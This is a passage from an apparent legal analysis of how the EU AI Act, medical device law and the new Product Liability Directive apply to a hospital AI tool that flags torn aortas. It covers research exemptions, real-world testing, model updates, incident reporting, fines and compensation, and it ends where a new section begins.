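The AI Act puts fewer duties on a hospital that builds its own diagnostic tool than on one that buys it. A hospital that buys C's tool will have to organise oversight, keep logs and monitor the tool under Article 26, while C has to satisfy a notified body. A hospital that trains its own adapter has none of these duties under the AI Act. It also needs no notified body, even if the tool adds an urgency label, because the hospital would then assess the tool itself.

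Device law and the practical work reduce this advantage. A hospital that builds its own tool must still meet the MDR's safety requirements and run a quality system, and it has no supplier to answer for the product. It also has less evidence. D sees only about five torn aortas a year, whereas C can collect cases from many hospitals, so a hospital like D may be unable to tell whether its tool catches a rare disease, even if it knows its patients better than C does.

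The lack of an outside check is therefore a greater concern than the paperwork the builder avoids. An assessor who asked how many cases of torn aorta D had tested would spot the problem at once. Freyer and colleagues fear that the proposed reform would leave in-house AI in routine use for long periods without such a check. They also warn that a commercial developer could supply software for a hospital to put into service under the hospital's responsibility, and so reach patients without its own conformity assessment.

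The current rule already leaves some room for that, because D can buy components. If B sells D an adapter and D builds, tests and maintains the tool around it, D has a good case for being the manufacturer. If B delivers a finished diagnostic tool and D only installs it, B has supplied a medical device and needs its own conformity assessment. Cases in between are harder, such as when a contractor trains the adapter in D's offices and is the only person who understands it.

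Hospital D can get some outside scrutiny without giving up the exemption. It could ask other hospitals for suitably anonymised notes from patients with confirmed tears, run its tool on them and publish the results. This would not be a transfer, because the tool would stay at D. Ten hospitals like D could provide 50 cases in a year.

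## Where the research exemption ends

A hospital or university that only studies a diagnostic tool usually has no duties under the AI Act. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) each contain a research exemption, and a project can lose one while keeping the other. The 2026 amendment left both unchanged.

### The two exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if they were developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". For example, a university that writes software to measure aortas on old scans for a study of ageing can use the finished research tool for years without the Act applying.

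Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service, even if the goal is a commercial product. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions".

*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026, npj Digital Medicine) argues that both exemptions rest on an outdated assumption that research and real-world use are easy to separate. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) warns researchers that the Act's obligations may apply to them.

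Recital 25 clarifies that "product-oriented" research is also exempt before release, but any resulting product must comply. Any other AI system that researchers use remains subject to the Act. If Hospital D buys a commercial screening tool and uses it only for a study, the exemption doesn't apply, as Meszaros and colleagues point out, because the maker didn't develop the tool solely for research. Once the high-risk duties start, Hospital D would have to keep logs and organise oversight even though no patient's care depended on the result.

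### From old notes to a product

Suppose a university trains an adapter for Company A's model on 20,000 of D's past emergency notes. It wants to build a tool that suggests diagnoses, and Company C may later sell the tool. The university and D are separate legal entities.

| Stage | Article 2(6) | Article 2(8) | Device law | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of old notes | Doubtful, because the goal is a clinical tool | Holds | Normally no clinical investigation | Legal basis and safeguards for research on health data |
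| Silent running beside doctors | Doubtful | Disputed | Depends on the study and the national authority | The same, now for current patients |
| Trial in which doctors see the output | Fails | Fails | Clinical investigation rules | The same, and consent to the trial doesn't replace it |
| Routine use after the trial | Fails | Fails | CE mark, unless the in-house rule applies | Rules for data used in patient care |
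| Publication of the adapter's weights | Doubtful | Fails if this counts as a release | Applies if the university gives the file a medical purpose | Check for patient data in the weights |
| Licence to C | Fails for C's product | Covers C's work until release | CE mark | Check that the original permission covers commercial use |

The Article 2(6) exemption is doubtful from the start because the university's research plan names a diagnostic tool as the goal. This doesn't matter while Article 2(8) applies, since that exemption doesn't depend on the university's purpose.

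Under the MDR, a clinical investigation is a systematic study involving human subjects that assesses a device's safety or performance. Reading the records of former patients doesn't normally qualify, though national law may still require an ethics committee's approval. Data protection law still covers the notes after names are replaced with codes, at least for D, which can link the codes back to patients. Under the amended Article 2(7), the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, apart from the Act's special rules on bias testing and sandboxes.

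If the Act doesn't apply to the project, the university may be unable to rely on Article 4a, which permits the use of sensitive data to find and correct bias. Applying that reading to a future product would defeat the legislators' aim of letting providers check for bias while they prepare. A project that relies on Article 2(6) has a weaker claim to this permission and would do better to use the research provisions in data protection law.

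#### Silent running

In the next stage, the tool reads each note as the nurse writes it, but its suggestions go to a research server where no doctor sees them. The Article 2(8) exemption still applies unless this counts as testing in real-world conditions. The Act doesn't define "real-world conditions", but it defines testing in them as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and verify that the system complies with the Act.

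The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Meszaros and colleagues think that running a diagnostic system silently may count as such testing, because the researchers are testing it for its clinical purpose even if they hide the output. The university would then need prior approval and the patients' consent. A test of only the hardware or the data connection could stay exempt.

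There is a good argument that the university should not need patients' consent to run the tool live if no doctor sees the list it produces. The tool's intended purpose is to inform a doctor's decision, which an unseen list cannot do. The university could also learn almost as much by copying the day's notes at midnight and running the same software on them, which would plainly be an analysis of old records. If D sees 5,000 patients with chest pain a year, it is hard to see why their consent should be required only for the live version. However, the definition does not require the output to reach anyone, so the university would be safer with the midnight copy unless it has the authority's view in writing.

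It also needs to decide what happens if the tool is right and the doctors are wrong. Suppose the server lists a torn aorta for a patient whom D is about to send home with acid reflux. If a researcher sees this and phones the ward, the output has reached a clinician and the test is no longer silent. If nobody looks at the server for three months, the patient may die. An ethics committee will want the research plan to cover such cases before the test starts.

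#### The trial

Once doctors see the suggestions and can act on them, Article 2(8) no longer applies. Although a trial is scientific research, the university would struggle to rely on Article 2(6), because the doctors are also using the output to treat patients, so research isn't the sole purpose. If Article 2(6) exempted every trial, Article 60, which regulates real-world testing, would also apply to very little.

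### Real-world testing under Article 60

Article 60 originally covered only systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. In July 2026, the European Union extended it to systems covered by the product laws in Section A of Annex I, which include both device regulations.

A test that meets all the conditions doesn't count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, so the university can run its trial before anyone has completed a conformity assessment. If the university breaks a condition, it loses this protection and may have put a high-risk system into service without meeting the requirements.

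The main conditions appear in *Article 60*, an annotated copy of the amended text:

- **Plan and approval.** The university submits a plan covering the test's aims, methods, participants, duration and monitoring. The market surveillance authority must approve it, but 30 days without an answer count as approval unless national law rules that out.
- **Registration.** The university registers the test in the EU database.
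- **Time limit.** The test may last no longer than necessary and at most six months. The university can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- **Consent.** Participants give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data.
- **Oversight.** Suitably qualified people at both the university and D oversee the test.
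- **Reversibility.** People must be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

The university and D must also agree on their roles, and they must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The authority can inspect the trial without notice. The university must report any serious incident and immediately reduce the risk. If it does not reduce the risk immediately, it must suspend or end the trial. The university is liable under the ordinary liability rules for any damage the trial causes.

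The time limit makes it hard to test a tool on rare conditions. D sees about five torn aortas a year, so the university would learn little about how often the tool catches them, even from an extended trial there. The MDR sets no fixed limit on the length of a clinical investigation, so a device trial that could once have run for three years may now have to include more hospitals instead.

The reversibility condition is easy to meet for a system that only lists suggestions, because a doctor can ignore them. It is harder to meet for an insulin pump that acts on its own predictions, because a nurse can stop the next dose but can't take back the last one. The condition applies to the system's output and doesn't mention the consequences, so such a pump might pass if staff can intervene before each dose. The authority approving the plan would have to decide whether that is enough.

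#### Clinical investigation rules

The trial must also follow the MDR's rules on clinical investigations, which require a detailed plan, an ethical review, informed consent and arrangements to compensate injured participants. If the tool is in class III, as seems likely, the university must wait for the national authority to authorise the trial, and silence doesn't count as approval. A trial of a non-invasive device in class IIa or IIb can normally start once the authority has validated the application, unless the ethics committee has rejected it or national law sets a stricter rule.

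Lawyers have read the joint FAQ MDCG 2025-6 differently on how the AI Act applies to clinical investigations. According to King & Spalding, the FAQ treats a clinical investigation as real-world testing under the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *EU new guidance on the interplay between medical device regulations*, the MDR and IVDR alone govern clinical investigations, and the AI Act adds no new requirements. But the FAQ dates from June 2025, when Article 60 of the AI Act didn't yet cover medical devices.

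The amended Article 60 is "without prejudice" to other laws on testing such products. This wording preserves the MDR's rules but doesn't expressly exempt a sponsor who follows those rules from Article 60, so the safer reading is that both apply. In practice, one set of documents could cover much of what both require, and the authority for medical devices will often supervise the AI too.

The AI Act and the MDR conflict over consent in emergencies. Article 61 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, requires participants to consent before they take part. Article 68 of the MDR allows consent to come later in some emergencies, for example if a patient arrives unconscious and treatment can't wait. It sets strict conditions, including that the study poses only minimal risk and burden compared with standard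 treatment.

If the AI Act's stricter rule prevailed, the trial would have to leave out some of the sickest patients, and its results could make the tool look better or worse than it is. The words "without prejudice" might solve this, but they refer only to paragraph 1 of Article 60, while the consent condition is in paragraph 4. Legislators probably didn't mean to rule out emergency research, but the university should still ask the authority to confirm this when it approves the plan.

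For a trial in December 2026, the MDR is more pressing than the AI Act. Article 60 of the Act has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that make a medical device high-risk don't apply until August 2028. The Act doesn't treat a trial that meets Article 60 as a release, so the trial also won't qualify the tool for the grace period given to systems released before August 2028.

### Regulatory sandboxes

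A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company or research group develops and tests an AI system under a plan agreed with the authorities. The European Union now requires every member state to have at least one running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other states. If a project includes real-world testing, the sandbox plan must incorporate the testing plan, so the university should not have to negotiate two documents.

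The university would get advice before its design is final. Article 57 would also protect it from fines under the AI Act if it followed the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but it would remain liable to injured patients. At the end, it would get a report that C could show to its notified body. The report doesn't replace the conformity assessment.

For some projects, the main benefit of a regulatory sandbox may be access to data. Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if they are developing AI in areas of substantial public interest, such as diagnosis. They must show that anonymised or synthetic data wouldn't be enough, and the processing must not lead to decisions affecting the patients whose data is used. This could help with training or silent running, but not with a trial in which doctors act on the output.

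The AI Office can set up a sandbox at EU level, but only for systems it supervises. It does not normally supervise medical devices, so the university would have to apply to a national sandbox.

### After the trial

Once D's doctors use the tool on a patient after the trial ends, it is in routine use, and neither exemption applies, even if the university goes on collecting data. The in-house device rule doesn't apply either, because the university made the tool and D is a separate legal entity. D has to switch the tool off until someone has taken it through a conformity assessment. A follow-up study would justify further use only if it also met the rules for trials.

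#### Publishing the weights

The university may want to post the adapter online so that other researchers can check its results. Meszaros and colleagues worry that researchers who make models freely available to hospitals or charities might have to comply with the whole Act, even if they have no commercial motive.

This is less likely for an adapter than for a finished tool. The Act defines placing on the market as first making an AI system or a general-purpose model available in the EU, and an adapter on its own is probably neither. Making available also means supplying it, paid or free, in the course of a commercial activity. But if the university gives D a complete tool for use on patients, it puts that tool into service, which doesn't require a commercial activity. A public web page where anyone can paste in a note and read a list of diagnoses would also be a system, and the university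 would have to look closely at what it tells people to use the page for.

Data protection may be the bigger obstacle to publication. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The adapter might reproduce parts of a patient's note if prompted in the right way. The university should test for this before posting the file, because it can't recall copies others have downloaded.

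#### Licensing the adapter to a company

If C licenses the adapter for a product, C becomes the provider of the new system and needs a conformity assessment. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a research model loses its exemption retroactively when someone discovers its commercial value, or is permanently barred from use outside research. Recital 25 suggests that the earlier research stays exempt and that the Act's duties begin when the product is released.

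The missing paperwork is harder to deal with. C will need the same details about the 20,000 notes as it would about Company B's training data. While the project was exempt, the AI Act didn't require the university to record these details, and the people who cleaned the data may have left. A research group that expects to license its work should keep these records from the start. It should also check what D, the ethics committee and the patients agreed to, because permission for university research may not extend to a company's product.

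### "Sole purpose" and research partnerships

Many research projects have a company among their partners, and some public funders require one. Suppose C pays a third of the university's costs in return for an option to license the adapter. The partners would struggle to claim that research is the project's only purpose, but until release they can rely on Article 2(8) instead.

The words "sole purpose" therefore matter mainly for finished systems that stay in use. For example, a university and C might share a program that labels old scans. The university uses the labels for a paper on ageing, and C uses them to train a product. Article 2(6) refers to "scientific research and development", which could cover both activities, but EU law has no harmonised definition of scientific research. Meszaros and colleagues consider the test to be whether the activity is exclusively scientific research,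 and treat an organisation's public or private status as only an indication. On that view, C's use makes the exemption harder to claim.

The drug industry reads the exemption more broadly. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations argues that AI systems "used solely for the purpose of medicines R&D" are exempt. That reading is plausible for a program that a drug company builds for its own laboratory. It is much weaker for a general product the company buys, because Article 2(6) also depends on why the maker developed it.

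A project can also move from clinical use to research. In one of the paper's examples, a team starts building a melanoma detector for patients but decides during development to finish it and use it only for research. Meszaros and colleagues find it unclear whether the exemption requires research to have been the sole purpose throughout. Exempting the system makes better sense, because Article 2(8) already covers the team's early work whatever its goal, and regulating the finished system over an abandoned plan would protect no patients.

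### Research-only labels

The university could publish its adapter labelled "for research only, not for clinical use". If D's IT department then built an interface for it and gave it to emergency doctors, D would be the provider of the resulting system, as with any tool it builds for itself. The label would not exempt D, because the exemption depends on what D's doctors use the system for. D might also be in breach of the licence.

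The label protects the university better, as long as it matches what the university does. Promoting the forbidden use would undermine the label, just as it would undermine a commercial provider's disclaimer. If the university's staff install the adapter at D, or its website advertises that three hospitals use it to diagnose patients, an authority could conclude that the university intended clinical use all along. A download by an unknown hospital is different, because the university had no part in how that hospital used the adapter.

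A "research use only" label does not by itself exempt a product from device law either. The IVDR excludes research-use-only products unless the manufacturer specifically intends them for diagnostic examinations. The MDR has no such category, so on software that reads emergency notes, the label matters only as evidence of the software's intended purpose.

Labels are one of several ways to stretch the exemptions. Meszaros and colleagues describe hypothetical workarounds. In one, a company splits a diagnostic platform into parts and declares only one of them for real-world testing. In another, a Belgian company trains a model on data it has collected and hires an Indian company to test it on patients in India. Meszaros and colleagues doubt that such methods would succeed, because the Act covers systems outside the EU that affect people inside it. This reasoning is weaker for the second example,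 because all the test patients are in India and no output need return to Europe. The Belgian company might well avoid Article 60, but it would still have to convince a notified body that results from Indian hospitals hold for European patients.

### The promised guidance

Researchers have asked the European Commission to explain how both exemptions work in practice. In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised to prioritise this, especially for pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices, but gave no date. Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026) reported the same request in January. The Commission listed no separate item on research among its guidelines planned for 2026, and it appears to have published no dedicated guidance on the exemptions by early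 December.

Meszaros and colleagues want the guidance to define real-world conditions, clarify silent running and explain how publicly funded researchers can pass their results to companies. They also suggest transparency requirements for projects with private partners. A clear rule on silent running would probably help hospitals most, because many will want to try a tool on current patients' notes before letting it influence care.

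## Model updates, incidents, fines and compensation

Company C's tool has passed its assessment, and doctors at Hospital D use it every day. Until now, C has run Company A's weights on its own machines, so the model changes only when C changes it. Suppose instead that C uses the model through A's servers, which also host Company B's adapter. If A then puts a newer model behind the same interface, a different model will process the triage notes, even though C's code and D's settings haven't changed.

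### When a new model needs a new assessment

The swap doesn't change the tool's intended purpose, so it is a substantial modification only if it affects the tool's compliance and C did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment. CERRE describes a vendor that significantly changes a recruitment tool's accuracy by replacing its model with a newer version. CERRE doesn't decide whether this is a substantial modification, but suggests that the Commission's guidelines should cover new functions that add risk and significant changes in performance, bias, robustness or interpretability.

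An unplanned swap will probably qualify even if the new model is better. C's instructions state accuracy figures, and its technical file describes the old model. After the swap, C has no evidence that those figures still hold.

B's adapter makes swapping the model riskier. B trained its correction UV to fix the errors of the old matrix W. The adapter won't load if the new model's layers are a different size. If the sizes match, it will load and apply the old correction to a matrix that may not need it.

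Suppose B retrains the adapter and C reruns its test on 400 confirmed torn aortas:

| Tears listed | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 patients | 360 (90%) | 364 (91%) |
| 350 men | 320 (91%) | 334 (95%) |
| 50 women | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) |

The new model looks slightly better overall, but it misses twice as many tears in women. If it misses 12 of the women's tears that the old model caught and catches 2 that the old model missed, the margin of error on the 20-point drop in the share detected is about 14 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. This swap would affect compliance even though the overall figure improved.

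A manufacturer that needs a new assessment after a modification doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect, according to the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which CERRE cites. C could reuse its work on the user interface and the log format, but it would have to redo nearly all its work on accuracy and bias.

If C didn't know about the swap, it is less clear who made the modification. Read literally, Article 25 could make A the tool's new provider. But an authority is unlikely to let C hand over its duties that way, because C chose to build a medical device on an interface that A could change at will, and A may not know the device exists.

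### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) lets C avoid a new assessment for some changes. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and that the original assessment covered are not substantial modifications. MDCG 2025-6 adds that the plan for these changes must describe the performance expected at the start and how the manufacturer will validate and manage the changes.

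This rule doesn't clearly cover a replacement model from A, because the replacement is not a system that continues to learn. C has a better argument from the definition of substantial modification, which excludes all planned changes. A plan that allows "any future model from A" would be too vague to count. A more convincing plan would allow only new versions of the same model family, and only if the tool still listed 90% of tears overall and did no worse than before in women and in patients over 80.

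Each new version should also be compared with the version that the notified body assessed, not just with the one before it. If each update may lower sensitivity by one percentage point, five updates could take it from 90% to 85% without breaking the rule. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but notes that this would add to the compliance burden.

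C also needs to be careful about how it tests a new model. Software companies often send a random share of users to the new version and compare the results. CERRE points out that such a test could count as either research or deployment of a modified system. For a diagnostic tool, deployment is the more natural reading if doctors see the new model's suggestions, because they will use them to treat patients.

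#### The test in device law

Under the MDR, C needs its notified body's approval for any change to an approved device that could affect the device's safety, performance or prescribed conditions of use. "Could affect" is a lower threshold than the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, so some changes that fall outside that definition will still need MDR approval. A new base model would normally need MDR approval.

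Under MDCG 2025-6, a planned change that meets Article 43(4) of the AI Act should not count as a change to the certified device under the MDR either. But that position, too, covers only systems that continue to learn. C should therefore ask its notified body whether a planned model swap still needs approval under the MDR. International device regulators were drafting guidance on change plans in June 2025, and EU guidance is expected to be based on it, according to MDCG 2025-6.

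CERRE recommends another device document, MDCG 2020-3, as a model for the AI Act's guidelines because it includes a flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes. However, the document concerns devices that still rely on certificates under the older device directives, so it can't settle C's case.

#### Pinned versions and notice periods

Version pinning means C's software always calls one named version of the model, which A promises not to alter. Without it, C can't know that the tool in use is the one the notified body assessed. C can also run a fixed set of notes through the tool every night and look for changed answers, but this only detects a swap after it has happened.

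A will eventually retire the pinned version, so the length of the notice matters too. Suppose B needs one month to retrain its adapter, C needs two months for testing and the notified body takes six, for a total of nine months. If A gives three months' notice, C will have no approved model for six months, and D will have to work without the tool. C should negotiate the notice period in its written agreement with A, or use a model whose weights it can store.

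### Tools already on sale

Under the grace period in Article 111(2), a diagnostic device that is on the market before 2 August 2028 stays outside the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly.

Recital 39 of the European Union's 2026 amendment explains that the grace period covers a type and model, not just individual copies. If C lawfully sells one copy in June 2028, it can sell identical copies to other hospitals in 2031 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The recital makes MDCG 2025-6 out of date on two points, since that 2025 document counted each copy separately and used the old date of August 2027.

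The grace period has no end date for most tools, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A new base model would probably end the grace period, because Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, and the model is the part of the tool that produces the diagnoses. A security patch that doesn't change the tool's answers would not end it. A compressed copy of the same weights, which runs faster but gives different answers for a few notes, is a less clear case.

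C can't easily argue that it had planned the new model. The exception for planned changes refers to the initial conformity assessment, and a tool from before August 2028 may never have had one under the AI Act. C could point to a change plan that its notified body accepted under the MDR, but no guidance confirms that this is enough.

The rule gives C a reason to keep an old model. If C moves to a better one in July 2028, before the cut-off, the tool stays exempt. If C waits until September, the tool needs a full assessment under the AI Act. After the cut-off, C saves money each year it doesn't update, while D's doctors work with an ageing model. The MDR limits the harm, because it still requires C to monitor the tool and correct safety problems. A may also force the change by retiring the old model.

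### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires C to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that it still complies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The 2026 amendment replaced a mandatory template for this plan with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish as part of guidance by 2 September 2027.

C can build the plan into the surveillance it already runs under the MDR. According to MDCG 2025-6, the main addition is that C must check, where relevant, how the tool interacts with other AI systems and software. This matters for connected products such as the risk score and ward alarm in CERRE's hospital example.

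Missed tears are hard to monitor because they are rare and often discovered at another hospital. A patient whom D sends home with a diagnosis of reflux may collapse two days later and be taken elsewhere. Even if C learns of every case, ten hospitals like D see only about 50 tears a year. On average, the tool would miss about five of them at 90% sensitivity and about ten at 80%.

Suppose C investigates whenever there are nine or more misses in a year. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, C has about a 69% chance of catching the fall within a year. If sensitivity hasn't changed, C will get a false alarm in about 6% of years. C could lower the threshold, but would then get more false alarms.

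C can spot some problems sooner by monitoring the tool's output instead of waiting for diagnoses. Ten hospitals that each see 5,000 chest-pain patients a year produce about 960 notes a week. If the tool normally lists a tear for 5% of them, it makes 48 listings a week. A drop to 3%, or 29 listings, would stand out within a week or two. It would give C reason to check whether the model, the notes or the patients had changed, though it wouldn't prove that the tool was missing tears.

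### Reporting a missed diagnosis

Suppose the patient with the torn aorta dies. The general rule in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

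For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports of only the last kind, made to an authority that each member state chooses, as the text on SpringLex shows. C would therefore report the death under the MDR's vigilance rules, not under Article 73. The MDR gives manufacturers at most 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health.

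C could argue with some force that an isolated missed tear in an ordinary note isn't an incident, because the instructions already state that the tool misses 10% of tears. That argument fails if C's software cut the note off, because that is a malfunction. If C is unsure whether a miss is an incident, the MDR still requires it to report within the time limit.

The same case can also require a report under the AI Act. Suppose C investigates and finds that the tool misses twice as many tears in patients who speak through an interpreter. If this amounts to unlawful discrimination, C has to report it separately, possibly to a different authority.

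The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports, with a template, in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Under the draft, a deployer's duty to inform the provider "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). D should therefore decide in advance who will inform the provider at a weekend.

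Before informing the authorities, C must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the incident's causes. This is difficult if the model runs on A's servers, because A could retire the version that read the patient's note. C's contract should require A to preserve that version after an incident. If the tool is still dangerous, D can stop using it while C keeps a copy for investigators.

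### Who supervises and who can impose fines

The AI Office supervises A's model, while national authorities supervise C's device and D's use of it. The authority for C will normally be the one that already oversees medical devices, though a member state can choose another. Article 75 excludes device-related systems from the AI Office's supervision, so the national authority would still supervise C's tool even if C and A belonged to the same corporate group.

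A national authority investigating the missed tear may need to know what A changed in its model. If it can't get the information, it can ask the AI Office, which can enforce access and must supply within 30 days whatever it considers relevant.

The main ceilings are in Articles 99 and 101 of the AI Act:

| Organisation | Breach | Who can impose the fine | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Duties of model providers | The Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
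| A | No written agreement under Article 25(4) | Probably the national authority | The same |
| B | No written agreement under Article 25(4) | Unclear | Unclear |
| C | High-risk duties, Article 25(2) or Article 25(4) | The national authority | The same amounts, but whichever is lower for small, medium-sized and small mid-cap companies |
| D | Deployer duties | The national authority | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, unless D is small enough for the lower limit |

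If C is a medium-sized company with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine for one of these breaches is €600,000. For A, with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The maximum for giving false or misleading information to an authority or a notified body is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital may face no fine.

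The 2026 amendment added breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) to the list of finable offences, so a supplier that refuses to agree on what information it will provide may now be fined. But the new entry covers the obligations of "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator doesn't include a company that supplies only a component. A is at least a model provider. B is probably neither a provider nor an operator, so it may have a duty under Article 25(4) that it can't be fined for breaching. Legislators presumably meant to cover everyone bound by Article 25(4), but a court may hesitate to extend a penalty beyond its wording.

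### Who pays the injured patient

Fines go to public budgets, so the patient or the family must claim compensation under other laws. The most important is the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", left products released on that day covered by neither the new directive nor the 1985 one. A correction in May 2026 changed it to "after 8 December".

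The new directive expressly treats software as a product. Its recitals, in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), add that this includes software that customers use over the internet, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The main rules for the example are these:

- C is liable for the whole tool, including defective components that it built in.
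- A and B can also be liable if their components made the tool defective. A contract can't limit what any of them owes the patient.
- Anyone who substantially modifies the tool outside C's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer.
- D counts as a manufacturer if it develops a tool for its own use. The recitals include products made for publicly funded services.

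A could argue that its weights are only information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. This argument is weak because C's software runs the weights to produce a diagnosis, and the definition of a component includes intangible items. A has a better defence if it released the weights as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. The directive then exempts A, and C is liable for the defect.

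Replacing the base model can change which law applies. The directive's test for substantial modification comes from product safety law, and under the directive's recitals a substantially modified product counts as newly released on the day of the change. So if C sold its tool in 2025 and substantially modifies it with a new base model in 2027, the new rules will probably apply to the tool. A substantial modification also restarts the ten-year limit on claims, which is longer for injuries that take years to appear.

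#### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed tear doesn't prove a defect, since no test or doctor finds them all. But courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and a tool that warns of dangerous diagnoses is fairly similar. Because a warning doesn't make a defective product safe, C can't escape liability just by printing the tool's error rate in the instructions.

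The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Courts must presume the defect in three situations:

- C fails to disclose relevant evidence after the patient has presented a plausible claim.
- The tool breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage.

If the case is too complex for the patient to prove, but the patient shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, the court must presume what the patient has shown to be likely. The recitals mention innovative medical devices and machine learning as sources of such complexity. Patients don't have to explain how the AI works. C can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

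The second presumption connects compensation to the AI Act. From August 2028, a patient could rely on a breach of the requirements for accuracy or data. Under the recitals, the presumption also applies to a product that lacks legally required logging. A patient harmed by a tool in the grace period can't use the AI Act this way and has to rely on the MDR, so the grace period weakens some patients' claims as well as saving C work.

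Logs can be deleted before a patient sues, because the AI Act's minimum retention period is six months, while the patient has three years to bring a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Courts can order C to disclose only evidence that it has. If C has properly deleted the log, both sides lose the best evidence of whether the software cut off the blood pressure reading.

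Causation is hard to prove because a torn aorta can kill patients even when doctors diagnose it at once. Suppose 80% of patients survive with prompt treatment and 30% survive if the hospital sends them home. Of every 100 patients sent home, 70 die, and prompt treatment would have saved 50 of those 70. If a patient was sent home and died, the chance that prompt treatment would have saved them is therefore about 71%. Whether that is enough depends on the national standard of proof. The family must also address the possibility that the doctor would have ignored a correct suggestion.

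#### Tracing the missed tear

The patient's claims depend partly on what went wrong:

| Cause | Possible product liability | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| A's model handles rare conditions poorly | C and A | A may argue that its general model was not defective, and that C chose it for an unsuitable task |
| B trained on too few tears | C and B | If B is a small company, C may have waived its right to recover the money from B |
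| C's software cut off the reading | C | A and B can show that the fault lay in C's design |
| A swapped the model without notice | C and A | C accepted A's updates, so it can't easily argue that the defect arose after the sale |
| D let staff treat the list as complete | C, but only if the tool was also defective | D's own liability depends on national law |

Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies then have to divide the cost among themselves. C will often be the easiest to sue, because its name is on the product and the patient doesn't have to work out which component failed. The waiver in B's case affects only how the companies divide the cost, so the patient can still sue B.

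D doesn't become liable under the directive just by using the tool. A patient who blames the doctor or the hospital must use national medical negligence rules, which often require proof that someone fell short of the proper standard of care. The EU-wide rules that help a patient prove a case against C don't apply to these claims. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier, by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI and letting courts presume a causal link in certain cases, but it announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

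If the tool was defective, the patient can recover the full amount from C even if the doctor also carelessly ignored the difference in blood pressure between the patient's arms. C can then try to recover part of it from D under national law. D's training records and C's warnings about omitted diagnoses would be important evidence in that dispute.

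## The proposal to regulate medical AI through device law

The high-risk duties cover Company C's tool because Section A of the AI Act's Annex I lists the two device regulations, the MDR and the IVDR, along with laws on products such as toys and lifts. Section B lists laws on cars, aircraft, trains and ship equipment and, since July 2026, machinery. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving the device regulations to Section B. If that becomes law before August 2028, most of the duties described so far may never apply to medical devices.

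### Sections A and B of Annex I

The classification test in Article 6(1) is the same for both sections, so an AI system in a car can be high-risk just like one in a ventilator. A high-risk system in a Section A product must meet all the requirements of the AI Act. But under Article 2(2), little of the Act applies to a high-risk system in a Section B product, mainly the classification rule, the Commission's duty to review the Act, and a group of articles that amend the sectoral laws.

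Those articles require the Commission to take the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15 into account when it writes detailed technical rules for cars or aircraft. They don't add the requirements to the sectoral laws themselves, so a car maker has no such AI duty until the Commission writes one, and the Commission's version can differ from the AI Act's. The instruction covers only the requirements for the system itself, so the Commission doesn't have to carry over the supply chain rules in Article 25 or the deployer duties in Article 26.

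The European Union's 2026 amendment, which changed both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, moved machinery out of Section A but left medical devices there.

### What the Commission proposed

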